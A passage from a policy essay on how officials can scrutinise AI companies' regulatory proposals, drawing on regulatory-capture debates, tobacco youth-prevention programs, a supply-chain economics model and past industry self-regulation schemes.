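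Later work has looked more closely at how safety research and technical standards can serve a company's interests. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety evaluations to steer regulators toward voluntary standards. Anthropic, for instance, wrote in 2024 that the immaturity of evaluation science was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". A test can still find real dangers even if it also helps its inventor argue against a law, and Yew and Judge don't claim that the evaluations are useless.

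Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a race between policymakers, who need time to learn what rules AI requires, and an industry whose political power grows in the meantime. The first companies in the market gain influence first, and they can lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach. Later companies then have a reason to copy that approach even if a better one exists. The argument is theoretical and includes no measurements, but an official can use it to check whether a rule requires a particular method that the company proposing it already uses. Callander also suggests creating a dedicated AI agency before the industry is strong enough to shape it.

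### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House AI czar until March 2026, is the most prominent person to accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. That claim fits poorly with California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed and which Governor Newsom had signed two weeks earlier, because the law's revenue threshold spares startups the heavier duties.

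Sacks made a more specific complaint in September 2026. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told Anthropic and OpenAI they were free to slow down on their own. He objected to their asking for relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would replace product liability. An official can check the text of a proposal for both, so this criticism is more useful than an accusation of fear-mongering. When *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported in December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day, Sacks dismissed the plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as regulatory capture.

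Suspicion of the companies crosses party lines. On the right, the Washington Examiner op-ed *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) predicts that tougher regulation would entrench Anthropic. On the left, Timothy Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants AI regulated but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

The free-market think tank R Street sets out the economic argument most fully. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere and casts them as the Baptists, with the leading AI companies as the bootleggers. R Street notes that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI models have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023, and that the technical lead has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind. Companies under that much competitive pressure have good reason to want rules that burden their rivals.

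These figures show a motive, but R Street doesn't identify an AI safety law that has driven out competitors. It prefers private governance, in which insurers, standards bodies and other private organizations compete to provide rules. Large developers could gain influence over those organizations too, since they would be among the biggest customers. Critics can also have their own interests. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those from companies that would benefit from no regulation.

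Amodei's main reply, reported in Fortune (2026), is that many of the rules Anthropic has favored exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or spending. He also says Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. The three state laws do exempt companies below a revenue threshold, so the usual argument about raising rivals' costs largely doesn't apply to startups.

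Thresholds don't remove every way a company could gain from a rule it proposes. They don't help a company that has just grown past the limit, or a large rival that uses a different technical approach. They also don't affect what a developer saves through preemption or a liability shield, such as the one OpenAI backed in Illinois.

Another reply is that most companies lobby for weaker rules. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, written in 2024 by a self-described member of the AI safety community, counted thirty lobbyists working on AI for Meta and cited about ten more at IBM. Both companies opposed strict regulation. The article also reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act while publicly calling for regulation. This matches what most of Wei's interviewees feared, and what happened to SB 53, which lost a requirement for outside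 audits shortly before it passed.

The evidence so far supports the fear that rules will be too weak more than the fear that they will be so strict that only the largest companies can survive them. But a company can want light duties for itself and heavy ones for a competitor, so an official should go through a bill clause by clause and note who benefits from each.

### Would the public lose anything if the company's gain were removed?

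A company's potential profit from its proposal is a reason to read the text more carefully, but it isn't evidence that the proposal is bad. Yandle wrote in 1999 that once people know his theory, they see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. If somebody profits from nearly every regulation, profit alone can't separate good regulations from bad ones. Rejecting every rule that benefits its corporate backers would have meant rejecting the CFC limits that DuPont supported, which helped protect the ozone layer.

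A more useful test is whether the public could get the same protection without the company's gain. In the scrubber case, a limit on sulfur emissions would have let each plant choose between scrubbers and cleaner coal, and the air could have been just as clean for less money. The FDA could likewise have regulated cigarettes without the preemption clause that Philip Morris was determined to keep. But governments could hardly have banned CFCs without creating the market for substitutes that DuPont gained from.

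The same question works for AI proposals. If a bill requires a testing method that the company proposing it already uses, a legislator can rewrite it to specify what the test must detect and let developers choose the method. Antitrust relief is harder, because competitors who agree to slow down together may need some legal protection. Congress could still limit that protection to agreements on safety measures, excluding prices and sales, and have a government agency supervise them.

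The legislator can then offer the company a version of the bill without the clauses that benefit the company but aren't needed to protect the public. The company may have good reasons to object, such as unworkable new wording, and should have a chance to explain them. But if it withdraws its support and can't explain how a deleted clause protects anyone else, that clause was probably what it wanted most.

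## Third step: ask whether the safeguard acts on the source of the harm

Some safeguards change a dangerous product, while others rely on people to be careful around it. A carmaker worried about accidents can fit better brakes or pay for road-safety posters aimed at pedestrians. The posters may do some good and cost far less, but they don't change the car. For each duty in a proposal, an official should work out who would have to act differently, and whether the company would have to change its product or its marketing.

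Tobacco companies left the best record of what can go wrong. Starting in the 1980s, they paid for programs that told American children not to smoke. Lawsuits later made public the companies' private papers about these programs, and researchers tested whether the advertisements worked.

### The tobacco companies' youth programs

Tobacco companies said publicly that they wanted to discourage young people from taking up smoking. In *Tobacco industry youth smoking prevention programs*, Landman, Ling and Glantz (2002) compared this claim with the companies' internal documents. They concluded that the industry started its prevention programs to forestall laws that would restrict it, then used them around the world to fight cigarette taxes, clean indoor air laws and limits on marketing.

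The companies' own definitions of success support this conclusion. UCSF's *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002) describes a Philip Morris document from 1991, years before the company asked for FDA regulation. According to the document, Philip Morris would count its youth initiatives as successful if they led to a "reduction in legislation introduced and passed" against its sales and marketing, and to new laws that favored the industry. In the mid-1980s the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, had asked its lobbyists to rate the programs as a legislative tool.

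Landman and her coauthors reviewed nearly 500 documents and found no industry study of whether the programs reduced smoking. Such a study could have stayed hidden, but poor record-keeping is a weak explanation for its absence, because the companies tracked publicity and legislation in great detail. The researchers were not neutral, since Landman worked for the American Lung Association of Colorado, but the most damaging statements come from the companies themselves.

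The programs presented smoking as an adult choice and did not discuss addiction, disease or the influence of cigarette advertising. A Tobacco Institute document expressed the hope that the adult-choice theme "might prevent or delay further regulation of the tobacco industry". The theme was also poorly suited to discouraging fourteen-year-olds, who may want to seem grown up.

Executives abroad made similar statements. Tobacco Tactics' *WHO on Education Strategy as Tobacco Tactic*, which reproduces part of a 2009 World Health Organization report, quotes a 1993 Philip Morris International memo. The memo proposed a campaign against juvenile smoking in Latin America to "ward off further attacks by the anti-tobacco movement". Twenty years earlier, at an industry meeting in Hong Kong, a British American Tobacco official called a proposal to shield young people from cigarette advertising "a phony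 way of showing sincerity".

Respectable partners made the programs more useful to the industry. In 1985 the National Association of State Boards of Education co-sponsored the Tobacco Institute's "Helping Youth Decide". SourceWatch's *Helping Youth Decide* quotes a talk in which someone from the institute said lobbyists had used the program in New Hampshire and Maryland to help head off bans on free samples and on transit advertising. The speaker also said testimony about it had helped defeat a half-cent cigarette tax in California that would have paid for anti-smoking education in schools.

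Tobacco companies also worked with shops. In June 1995 Philip Morris announced a voluntary program to keep cigarettes away from minors, which included minimum-age signs for retailers. The industry also promoted "We Card", a campaign reminding shop staff to check customers' ages. According to the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, California's health department found that stores with industry signs sold illegally to minors much more often than stores with government signs. Careful shopkeepers may have been more likely to put up the government signs, so this doesn't prove that the industry signs failed, but it does give officials a reason to count illegal sales instead of signs.

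Tobacco companies sometimes backed programs with good credentials. *Avoiding “Truth”* (Mandel, Bialous and Glantz, 2006) examines why two of them promoted Life Skills Training, a school drug-prevention course recommended by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Even a good program can displace a stronger measure, so an official should also ask what a company's offer might displace.

### Did the advertisements work?

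In 1998 Philip Morris began a national television campaign called "Think. Don't Smoke", in which young role models explained why they didn't smoke. In February 2000 the American Legacy Foundation, created by the tobacco companies' settlement with 46 states, launched a rival campaign called "truth", whose advertisements attacked the industry. The best known featured body bags and the statistic that tobacco killed 1,200 people a day.

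*Getting to the truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002) compared the "truth" and Philip Morris campaigns using telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds just before "truth" began and about ten months later. Young people who had seen "truth" held stronger anti-tobacco attitudes, while those who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements generally did not. The Philip Morris viewers were also more open to smoking. The Communication Initiative's *Getting to the Truth* adds that agreement with several beliefs central to "truth" moved 6.6 to 26.4 percent in the intended direction between the surveys.

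According to *Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich, 2002), the foundation's own report on the surveys, interviewers reached 3,439 people aged 12 to 17 in the first survey and 6,233 in the second, with response rates of about 52 percent. In the second survey, 75 percent could recall a specific "truth" advertisement and 66 percent a Philip Morris one.

These surveys can't establish that the Philip Morris campaign made anyone more interested in smoking. The campaign was already on the air before the first survey, so there is no baseline. Teenagers who were already curious about cigarettes may also have paid more attention to the advertisements. The bias could also run the other way, because the Philip Morris spots appealed most to teenagers who had already decided not to smoke. If those teenagers also remembered the spots best, the survey would have made the campaign look better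 than it was.

The evaluators also had a stake in the result. The American Legacy Foundation owned "truth", sponsored the surveys and employed some of the researchers. Lawrence Journal-World's *Philip Morris campaign against teen smoking backfires, study finds* reported that Cheryl Healton, the foundation's president and one of the study's authors, told Philip Morris to pull its advertisements "off the air at once". An official should be as wary of an advocacy group that evaluates its own program as of a company that does so.

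Philip Morris replied that it had tested its advertisements rigorously. According to California Healthline's *Philip Morris Anti-Smoking Ads Do Not Work, Could Undermine Other Prevention Efforts*, the company required more than 90 percent of test viewers to agree that a spot "clearly communicates a 'no smoking' message". The test measured whether viewers understood the message, but most teenagers can understand that they are being told not to smoke and still do it.

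Later research by some of the same team weakened the claim of harm. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) used a survey that followed young people over time. Those who recalled the Philip Morris campaign became more likely to say they would smoke soon, but not significantly more likely to start. Those who recalled "truth" started less often. The review *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010* reports an estimate that "truth" may have kept as many as 450,000 young people from starting between 2000 and 2004.

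*Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded smoking prevention advertising on youth smoking-related beliefs* (Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues, 2006) avoided relying on memory by using television ratings to estimate how many of the advertisements young people in each media market had probably seen. It then compared these estimates with a federal survey of 103,172 students in grades 8, 10 and 12, adjusting for cigarette prices, smoke-free laws and other anti-smoking advertising.

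The companies' advertisements for young people generally had no beneficial effect, and those urging parents to talk to their children about smoking had worse results. In grades 10 and 12, students with more exposure to the parent advertisements had 12 percent higher odds of having smoked in the past month (95 percent confidence interval: 4 to 19 percent). If 20 percent of students would otherwise have smoked, odds 12 percent higher would raise that to about 22 percent.

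Cheryl Olson, a public health researcher who advised Philip Morris, attacked the study in *An Insider's View of Philip Morris' Anti-Smoking Campaign*. The average student had seen an estimated 1.13 of the parent advertisements in four months, or about 34 seconds of television, and she doubted that so little exposure could change anyone's behavior. She also thought the researchers should have demanded a 99 percent confidence interval because they had so many students. Finally, she objected to their combining youth advertisements from two companies with different approaches.

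The choice of confidence interval doesn't matter much for the smoking result, because a rough recalculation from the published figures gives a 99 percent interval of about 2 to 22 percent, which still excludes zero. Olson's point about exposure is harder to dismiss. Markets with more advertising may have differed from the others in some way the adjustments didn't account for, and a small difference of that kind could produce a small effect in a very large sample. But Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids notes that a 2005 study with the same method found benefits from state-run campaigns, so the method can detect advertising that works.

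Only a randomized experiment can separate the effect of an advertisement from differences among the teenagers who see it. *Industry sponsored anti-smoking ads and adolescent reactance* (Henriksen, Dauphinee and colleagues, 2006) reports one that Stanford researchers ran with 832 students aged 14 to 17 at a large public high school in California. Some students watched five anti-smoking advertisements from Philip Morris or Lorillard, another cigarette company. Others watched five from the American Legacy Foundation, and the rest watched five about drunk driving.

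The students' intention to smoke was about the same in every group, but those who had watched the companies' advertisements liked tobacco companies more. Since the researchers assigned the advertisements at random, this is good evidence that the advertisements caused the warmer feelings. The experiment is weaker evidence about smoking itself, because it took place in one school, measured intentions immediately after viewing, and detected no effect on intentions from the foundation's advertisements either. Five short films may be too few to change whether a teenager plans to smoke.

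None of these studies found that the companies' advertisements reduced smoking. The evidence that they increased it is weaker, though the US Surgeon General's 2012 report concluded that the industry's youth programs "are ineffective or serve to promote smoking among youth" (quoted in CDC's *Evidence Brief*). The best-supported effect is that the advertisements improved the companies' image, as their executives had wanted.

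### Juul goes to school

Juul Labs, whose e-cigarettes became popular with American teenagers, repeated much of this a generation later. A company memo reached California's education department in December 2017. According to BuzzFeed News' *A Stanford Professor Says Juul Stole Her Anti-Vaping PowerPoint Slides*, the memo described a planned school curriculum as an alternative to "traditional prevention programs and discipline" and said the material drew on Stanford Medicine, among other sources. The CDC notes that Juul also offered school districts $10,000 to use the curriculum.

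Bonnie Halpern-Felsher, the Stanford psychologist in the headline, had created her own tobacco prevention toolkit. In July 2019 she gave the US House of Representatives a slide-by-slide comparison, *Comparison of JUUL Labs, Inc Prevention Curriculum with Stanford Tobacco Prevention Toolkit* (Halpern-Felsher, 2019), which includes screenshots of instructions that she said Juul had copied.

The omissions matter more here than the copying. Fortune (2018) summarizes an analysis in the Journal of Adolescent Health that found the curriculum left out the very high nicotine levels in Juul's product and the fact that young people are more susceptible to addiction. It barely mentioned Juul by name. It offered mindfulness exercises, but the CDC found no evidence that these prevent tobacco use.

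Halpern-Felsher was a coauthor of that analysis, so much of the criticism comes from the creator of a competing course. The criticism also concerns what the curriculum taught, and doesn't show whether students who took it vaped more or less. But anyone can check whether a lesson on vaping mentions how much nicotine is in the device. *New image, same tactics* (2024), a review of the tobacco and vaping industries' methods, lists such youth programs among the ways vaping companies present themselves as partners in public health.

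### Who has to act?

In all these programs, somebody other than the manufacturer had to solve the problem. A child had to refuse a cigarette, a parent had to start a conversation, or a shop assistant had to ask for ID. The manufacturer could keep selling the same product with the same marketing. If the program failed, the blame would naturally fall on the child, the parent or the shop.

The programs also left out the measures with the best evidence. The CDC lists higher prices, smoke-free air laws and strong media campaigns as proven ways to keep young people from using tobacco. It describes a minimum sales age of 21, limits on flavors and keeping tobacco behind the counter as promising. The companies fought taxes and smoke-free laws while running their youth programs. An official can therefore ask independent experts which measures work before reading a company's list, then ask the company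 why any are missing.

A duty on a shop or a user is not necessarily a bad sign. A minimum sales age and a voluntary reminder to check ages both depend on shop assistants, but only the minimum age can reduce sales and expose shops to state fines if they break it.

The same distinction applies to AI. For each of several common risks, the table gives one response that leaves the model unchanged and another that changes the model or how the developer releases it.

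| Risk | Leaves the model alone | Changes the model or its release |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Terms of service forbid it | The developer removes dangerous material from the training data and blocks such requests |
| Criminals use a model to break into computers | Officials advise the public to install updates | The developer offers the strongest hacking abilities only to customers it has checked |
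| An AI agent deletes a customer's files | A warning tells users to supervise the agent | The developer makes the agent ask before any action it can't undo |

Some measures involve both sides. Developers have to build parental controls for chatbots, for example, and parents have to turn them on. An official should find out how many parents do, and what protection a child has if they don't.

A duty can also fall on the right company and still change little. The three state frontier laws bind the developer, the company that can alter the model, but they mostly require it to publish and report. If outsiders then notice that a model is dangerous, somebody still has to fix it.

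The same question applies to how the proposal measures success. A company may offer to report how many people completed a safety course, downloaded a guide or saw a warning. These numbers can rise while harm stays the same. Fewer successful attempts to get dangerous instructions from a model, or fewer accidents per million agent tasks, would be much better evidence that the safeguard works. Someone other than the company should collect the data.

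### Why a weak rule on only one company can lower safety

A cigarette company makes a finished product, but an AI product often passes through several organizations. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) divides this supply chain into the developer that trains the model, the deployer that adapts it for a particular purpose, and the user. Nobody in the chain sees the whole system. For example, a hospital that deploys a chatbot knows more than the developer about how its doctors will use it, but may not know about weaknesses that arose in training.

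*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to explain how regulating only the business closest to the customer can backfire. In the simplest version, a developer first brings a general-purpose AI model to some level of safety. A business then adapts the model and can make it safer. Each company pays for the safety it adds, and the cost rises with the square of the amount, so adding twice as much safety costs four times as much. A safer product earns more revenue, which the companies share.

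Let a be the safety that the developer supplies and b the safety of the finished product. If the two companies split the revenue equally and have the same costs, their profits are

developer's profit = b/2 − a²

business's profit = b/2 − (b − a)²

With no regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the finished product's safety level, for a total of 0.5, because adding more would cost the company more than its half of the extra revenue.

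Now suppose the government requires the business's finished product to reach 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 it already reaches. The developer can then supply no safety at all, because the business must add the full 0.49 or leave the market. The business would make almost no profit by staying, but that is still slightly better than leaving. Safety drops to 0.49, and the developer saves the cost of its own safety work.

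Laufer and colleagues use this floor of 0.49 as an example, along with a stronger rule that covers both companies. The table shows the results of their formulas for both examples and for a rule that covers only the developer.

| Rule | Developer adds | Business adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Business's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Finished product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
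| Developer's model must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer's model must reach 0.5 and finished product 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but a weaker rule can do more damage. With these numbers, any floor on the finished product between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the developer stop contributing. A floor just above 0.375 would reduce safety by about a quarter. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, and one at 0.5 or above can't make the product less safe than it was before the rule.

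A developer might lobby for a rule on its customers because it can profit from one. It earns 0.245 when a weak rule binds only the business, compared with 0.188 under no regulation and 0.125 when the rule binds only the developer. A developer that says the government should regulate "uses, not technology" may sincerely believe it, but it could also earn more under such a rule.

The last row shows a more hopeful reason for a company to ask for regulation. Both companies earn more when each has to do its share, and the product is twice as safe as with no rule. A promise alone wouldn't achieve this, because once the developer had paid for a safer model, the business would do better by cutting back on its own contribution, and the developer knows this in advance. A law makes the promise believable. So a company that asks for strict duties on itself and its customers may expect to profit from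 them, and the public may gain too.

Laufer and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond these numbers. In the later version of their paper, the companies invest in both performance and safety. The researchers prove that some weak rule will backfire whenever both companies would invest in both without regulation, as long as costs follow the same general pattern. A rule that binds both companies can also backfire if it is weak and falls mostly on the business. A rule on the developer alone doesn't backfire, though it may leave safety lower than a good rule on both would.

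This effect comes from a theoretical model, and no one has measured it in a real AI market. The model treats safety as a single quantity and assumes that the business can make up whatever the developer leaves out. It also assumes strict penalties for breaking the rule. For some risks, the real situation could be worse than in the model. A hospital can check a chatbot's medical answers, but it can't easily remove knowledge of biological weapons that the chatbot acquired in training. Businesses also sometimes weaken the developer's protections when they adapt an AI model, which is a good reason to regulate them as well.

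In the model, the developer loses only revenue when the product is less safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), another model of the AI supply chain, likewise assumes that the developer isn't liable for accidents, since it doesn't fully control what its customers do. If injured people could sue the developer, it would have more reason to keep investing in safety, even if a safety rule applied only to its customers. Losing that incentive is another drawback of a liability shield like the one in Illinois SB 3444.

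*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes from the economics of accident law the principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. Where several parties can each reduce it, all of them should bear some liability, because a party with nothing to lose will probably do too little. To apply this to a proposal, an official can list what the developer, the deployer and the user could each do about the risk, and what each would lose by not doing it. If the developer could do the most but would lose the least, the proposal assigns duties to the wrong parties.

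### Where the comparison with tobacco fails

Cigarettes kill many people who smoke them exactly as the manufacturer intends. AI models have large legitimate uses in medicine, science and ordinary work, most of which don't depend on the dangerous uses. A tobacco company whose program to prevent youth smoking succeeded would have lost its future customers. An AI developer that stops its model from helping with weapons loses very few customers and may attract businesses that want a safer product. AI companies therefore have less reason than tobacco companies did to want their safeguards to fail, although a safeguard can still cost them money or delay a launch.

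The evidence about motives is also different. Researchers could establish what tobacco executives intended because lawsuits had opened their files, but no comparable archive exists for AI companies. A developer that recommends user education may honestly think it is the best available measure, and its resemblance to "Think. Don't Smoke" doesn't prove otherwise. But an official doesn't need to know the motive to see that a proposal leaves the model unchanged.

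The user is also sometimes the right person to act. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its accounts knows which payments are unusual, and the developer doesn't. An accountant who relies on a chatbot's figures should check them. Even the best model will need some supervision by its users.

Car safety is a better model for these cases than tobacco. Seat belts protect only passengers who buckle them, but the law requires manufacturers to install them in every car. Many countries also require an alarm that sounds when the driver forgets to buckle up. An equivalent AI rule would require the developer to build the control, switch it on by default and test it with ordinary users, including careless ones. The developer would then have to design for users who forget.

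## Fourth step: compare it with how earlier industry regimes turned out

Chemical makers, carmakers, food companies and nuclear operators have promised to police themselves, and researchers have measured what several of those promises achieved. An AI proposal will usually resemble at least one of these earlier efforts. Pollution and accidents have also fallen in industries with no such program, so a decline alone does little to prove that a program worked. An official needs to know what the companies promised, who checked that they complied, and how the researchers estimated what would have happened without the program.

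### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered, because most Americans didn't distinguish one company from another. By 1990 only 14 percent viewed the industry favorably, down from 30 percent in 1980. In 1989 the main American trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt.

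The codes listed more than 100 management practices but required no particular results. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one.

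King and Lenox studied the toxic emissions of 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and counted a plant as dirty for its kind if it emitted more than predicted.

Companies in the program were dirtier than comparable non-members in 1990, which suggests that some had joined for protection. They also improved more slowly over the next six years, though that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between companies. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the period, but members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members sped up. The program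 may have contributed to the non-members' faster improvement by turning activists' attention to them.

Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that emissions reports don't show. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this problem with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join, and its membership then also covers its Louisiana plant, which nobody pressed it to clean up.

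By this method, plants whose owners joined emitted 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants whose owners stayed out. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 percent a year, so joining cancelled out nearly four years of average cuts.

That estimate assumes that Dow's troubles in New Jersey affect pollution in Louisiana only through Dow's membership in Responsible Care. The program would look worse than it was if Dow moved dirty work from New Jersey to Louisiana, and better if Dow copied cleaner equipment across. The two teams agree that membership brought no measurable improvement in pollution, but the evidence that it made pollution worse is weaker.

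The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a drop of 69 percent. When they matched members with similar-looking non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, a reduction that would still save a lot of money.

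The program may have done better on accidents than on routine emissions because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbors bear most of the harm from emissions. If AI follows the same pattern, a developer's voluntary program would do more to stop thieves from copying its model than to stop customers from misusing it.

King and Lenox hoped that outside checks would fix the program, and the industry was already moving toward them. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman responded to their findings by saying that "a modernized management system" had replaced the old codes. From 2005, every member had to pass an outside audit.

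Two studies found that the audits made no measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant difference between members and non-members in how their emissions changed after 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect, though both studies could have missed a small benefit.

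The auditors may have done their job properly. They checked whether a company had a system for managing its safety and environmental work, and a company can have a well-documented system and still pollute. Illinois's AI audit has a similar limit, because the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework.

### European carmakers and carbon dioxide

In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer by 2008, down from 185 in 1995. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to reach the same average by 2009. Anyone could check these promises, because governments recorded the official test result of every new car sold.

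The carmakers missed the target. Well before the deadline, a European Commission official told Just Auto to expect 145 to 148 grams (*Cars won't make 08 CO2 goal*). The official said this was "common knowledge within the commission, but it's politically incorrect to say it". The actual figure was higher still. The average new car sold in the European Union in 2008 emitted about 154 grams, so the industry had made roughly two-thirds of the promised cut. The European Commission (2010) judged that its strategy, which also included fuel labels and taxes, had "only partly achieved" its objectives.

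The promise bound the association as a whole. No carmaker had its own target, so each could leave the expensive work to the others, and none would pay a fine if the industry failed.

In 2009 the European Union passed a law instead. The European Parliament's *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars* (2009) gives the new limit as an average of 130 grams, which the law phased in between 2012 and 2015. Each manufacturer had its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and owed a fine for every gram above it, multiplied by the number of cars sold. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by the campaign group Transport & Environment, credits the broken promise with inspiring the law. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009), lawmakers acknowledged progress toward 140 grams but did not expect to reach their wider goal of 120 without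 further measures.

Official emissions then fell about twice as fast. They had dropped by 2.4 grams a year between 1995 and 2008, and they dropped by more than 5 grams a year over the next five years, to about 127 grams. We can't credit the law with all of this. Every major carmaker had made the promise and then came under the law, so there is no other group to compare them with. Transport & Environment notes that record oil prices and new car taxes were also pushing emissions down.

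Part of the improvement also appeared only in laboratory tests. Carmakers got better at the official test, and the gap between test results and emissions on the road grew from about 9 percent in 2001 to about 40 percent in 2015. An AI law that names one safety test would run the same risk, since developers could train their models to pass it.

The voluntary target did make failure easy to see, because legislators could point to a number the industry had chosen and missed. But the law came eleven years after the promise, and Europeans bought well over 100 million new cars in the meantime. Egorov and Harstad warn about this kind of delay in their model of self-regulation.

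### England's Public Health Responsibility Deal

In 2011 the British government invited companies and other organizations in England to make voluntary pledges on alcohol, food, exercise and health at work. Andrew Lansley, the health secretary who set up this Responsibility Deal, said it would bring "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, who evaluated the deal, report in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (2018) that it had 776 partners by May 2017.

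Representatives of major industries held 16 of the 21 seats in the group overseeing the Deal. Alcohol companies and their trade associations held 11 of the 15 seats in the alcohol network, including the chair. Six health organizations, including the British Medical Association, walked out of that network before the launch because they thought industry's interests were coming first.

Most of the pledges companies chose were promises to inform people. The food pledges included no price changes, marketing restrictions or sugar reductions, the measures the best evidence on diet supports.

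The evaluators could not measure the Deal's effect on health directly, because there was no baseline and no comparable country or group without a Deal. So they read the companies' plans and judged whether each activity would have happened anyway. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public Health Responsibility Deal unlikely to be an effective response* reports that, of 432 alcohol activities, the Deal had clearly prompted 49 (11 percent) and may have prompted another 104. The other 279 had already happened or were under way when the Deal began. The Deal had probably brought about 26 percent of the activities in food, 15 percent in exercise and 7 percent in workplace health.

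A business participant told the evaluators much the same, guessing that "99% of them will be what people are doing, anyway". Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) found in *The Public Health Responsibility deal* that about 14 percent of the alcohol progress reports for 2014 were identical to those for 2013.

These findings depend on how the evaluators read paperwork that companies wrote. If a company started an activity early because it knew the Deal was coming, the evaluators would have counted it as already under way. So the Deal's true contribution may be somewhat higher than 11 percent, though probably not high enough to justify Lansley's claim.

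Salt is a fairer test, because the same food companies had just been through a different voluntary program. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"* describes how the Food Standards Agency, a government body, published salt targets for 85 types of food in 2006. The agency tracked the salt in products and used urine samples to measure how much people ate. Between 2004 and 2011, salt levels fell by 57 percent in breakfast cereals and 25 percent in sweet biscuits. Average intake dropped from 9.5 grams a day to about 8.1, which was well short of the 6-gram goal but a large change for a voluntary program.

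The Responsibility Deal then gave food companies more freedom to set and monitor their own salt targets. *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake* (Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues, 2019) found that before the deal, daily salt intake was falling by 0.20 grams a year for men and 0.12 grams for women. After 2011, it fell by only 0.11 and 0.07 grams a year. The researchers estimated that if nothing changed, the slowdown could cause about 26,000 extra cases of heart disease and stroke and 3,800 of stomach cancer between 2019 and 2025.

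Those projections assume the earlier pace could have continued. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought salt reduction had stalled because many people dislike unsalted food, and doubted the link between salt and stomach cancer. Companies probably made the easiest cuts first, so some slowdown was likely under any program.

The Deal also gave the drinks industry something to bargain with. The government announced a minimum price for alcohol in 2012 and dropped it within about a year. According to The BMJ's *Is the billion unit pledge just window dressing?*, the industry had threatened to leave the Deal unless it got what it wanted. Scotland adopted a minimum price in 2018, and its public health agency later estimated that the policy had reduced deaths wholly caused by alcohol by about 13 percent. A voluntary scheme can therefore harm the public more than its own results suggest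 if ministers give up a better policy to keep companies in it.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company running a commercial reactor joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees's book about INPO, takes its title from the executives' belief that one more serious accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry.

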